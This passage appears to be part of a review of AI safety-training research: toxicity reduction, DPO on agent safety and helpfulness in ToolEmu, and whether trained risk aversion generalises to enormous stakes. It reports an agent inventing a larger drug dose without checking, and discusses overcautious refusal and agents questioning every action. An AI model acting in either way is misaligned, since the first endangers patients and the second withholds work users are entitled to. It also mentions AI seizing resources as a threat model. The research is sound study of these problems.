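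On TET, a set of prompts that draw toxic text from models, the average toxicity score of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 11.2 to 3.3, compared with 6.1 for STAIR, an existing safety method. Its helpfulness score rose from −0.12 to 1.41. For Qwen2.5-3B, replacing Bi-GRPO with ordinary GRPO raised toxicity only from 6.8 to 7.5, while having the model judge risk without the graph raised it to 14.0. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the graph stage, and Bi-GRPO mainly made the answers more helpful.

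Pan and colleagues designed the method to correct safety training that makes models refuse too harshly and withhold useful information. They fault prompt engineering and model editing for generalising poorly to unseen harmful scenarios, but they don't separately test their own method on such scenarios. TET's scores measure insults, profanity, threats and other toxic language, which a leaked medical list wouldn't contain. The scoring also overlaps with training, because the toxicity classifier helped build the training data and the helpfulness model supplied part of the reward. WALKSAFE is evidence that a model can learn to answer the harmless part of a toxic prompt, but it provides little evidence about new combinations.

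### Agents that act before they check

An agent can cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. In one task from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, a user asks an agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Qwen2.5-7B found an order for 1,000 mg twice a day and changed it to 1,500 mg, a figure it had made up. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether DPO could correct this behaviour.

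All 19 open-weight models tested scored poorly on safety, and they typically acted at the first opportunity without gathering information. The four that were chosen for further training came from four developers and had already been through safety training. Their training methods differ and aren't fully public, so the failure can't be attributed to any one method. The results suggest that learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach an agent to check before it acts. Refusing can also be dangerous, for instance when the task is to send firefighters to a burning building.

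Plaut collected 3,888 runs from 27 models and model variants. Two language models scored each run from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. He paired runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. He then trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using the scoring model that hadn't supplied the training scores.

DPO on the safety pairs made the agents much safer on the held-out tasks. Given the dosage request again, the trained Qwen model asked for the new amount. Plaut then trained the safer models on the helpfulness pairs, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

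$$\frac{\text{safety after both stages}-\text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only}-\text{safety after helpfulness training only}}$$

With invented scores of 1.4 for the model trained only on helpfulness, 2.6 for the one trained only on safety and 2.4 for the one trained on both, this would be (2.4 − 1.4)/(2.6 − 1.4), or 83%. The actual average was 84%, and individual models ranged from 64% to just over 100%. When the order was reversed, the later safety training removed nearly all of the gains in helpfulness.

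This is encouraging, because earlier research on chat models found that later training easily erodes safety. But the agents' extra caution also persisted. Across all the training runs, safer agents were less helpful ($R^2=0.77$), and training on both aims at once didn't improve this trade-off. An office assistant that questioned every email would keep its safety score but be too unhelpful to use. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective.

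Some runs in Plaut's data scored well on both measures, usually because the agent looked up what it needed and then acted, or offered the user clear options. DPO training didn't produce this behaviour. One possible reason is that a total refusal normally gets the top safety score, so it can serve as the chosen run in a safety pair. ORPO's imitation term might help if developers used only runs that scored well on both measures as the chosen runs, since the model would then copy an agent that checks and still finishes the job. This is untested, because Plaut studied only DPO, on one benchmark.

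### From small stakes to enormous ones

The amount at stake is another element that training may never cover. Some researchers hope to make AI systems averse to risk, so that a system with bad goals would choose a modest but likely payment for cooperating over a small chance of seizing vast resources. Developers can train this safely and cheaply only on small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes far larger than the world economy.

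The target is an agent that values $x$ dollars at $u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$. The sure amount that it finds just as good as a gamble $X$ is

$$-100\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-0.01X}\big]$$

A coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to this agent, so it prefers a sure $40. It still accepts some gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600, which it values at $138 and takes over a sure $5. For huge prizes the exponential term vanishes, so a gamble's value depends only on the chance of winning nothing. A 90% chance of a million dollars is worth $230 to the agent, and a 50% chance of a trillion dollars is worth only $69.

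When the stakes are enormous, choosing the more likely prize is usually right, and a model can follow that rule without having learned the curve. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B chose the safe option at these stakes.

| Training on small gambles | Safe choices at enormous stakes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| SFT on worked answers | about 70 |
| Tie training (SFT that includes questions with equally good options) | about 70 |
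| DPO | 52 |
| Activation steering | 39 |

Much of the learned caution carried over, but even the best models took the dangerous gamble about a third of the time, which is far too often for a failsafe. SFT did better than DPO, contrary to the view that models learn only the surface of a preference from imitation and need contrasting answers to learn the preference itself. However, the training data weren't equal, since SFT used 1,000 worked answers and DPO used 600 pairs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ORPO or online reinforcement learning, but they did train a reward model that scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. Judging was again easier than choosing, so online training with that reward model would be worth trying.

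All the questions in that training had the same form, a menu of options with stated probabilities. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) removed parts of this form, for instance by putting the probabilities into words, asking for a tool call, or letting the model divide a budget freely. Without the menu, models trained with SFT, tie training or DPO often answered in their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble. Critics attribute this kind of failure to ORPO, saying that the model learns a format without the judgement behind it. But DPO, which has no imitation term, failed in the same way, which suggests that the uniform training data was the cause.

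Dhoot and colleagues tried a method closer to on-policy self-distillation. They gave a frozen copy of the model a description of a risk-averse character, then trained the model to move its own answers to 960 varied, open-ended situations towards the copy's predictions. None of the situations was a two-option menu with numerical probabilities. On two Qwen models, the best version chose correctly in 90% and 95% of the altered tests, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on menus.

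That lead is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of twelve versions of the description. On two Gemma models, training on menus did as well as character training or better. After character training, the larger Gemma model also answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test how much risk it should accept. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, though nobody had trained them to do so.
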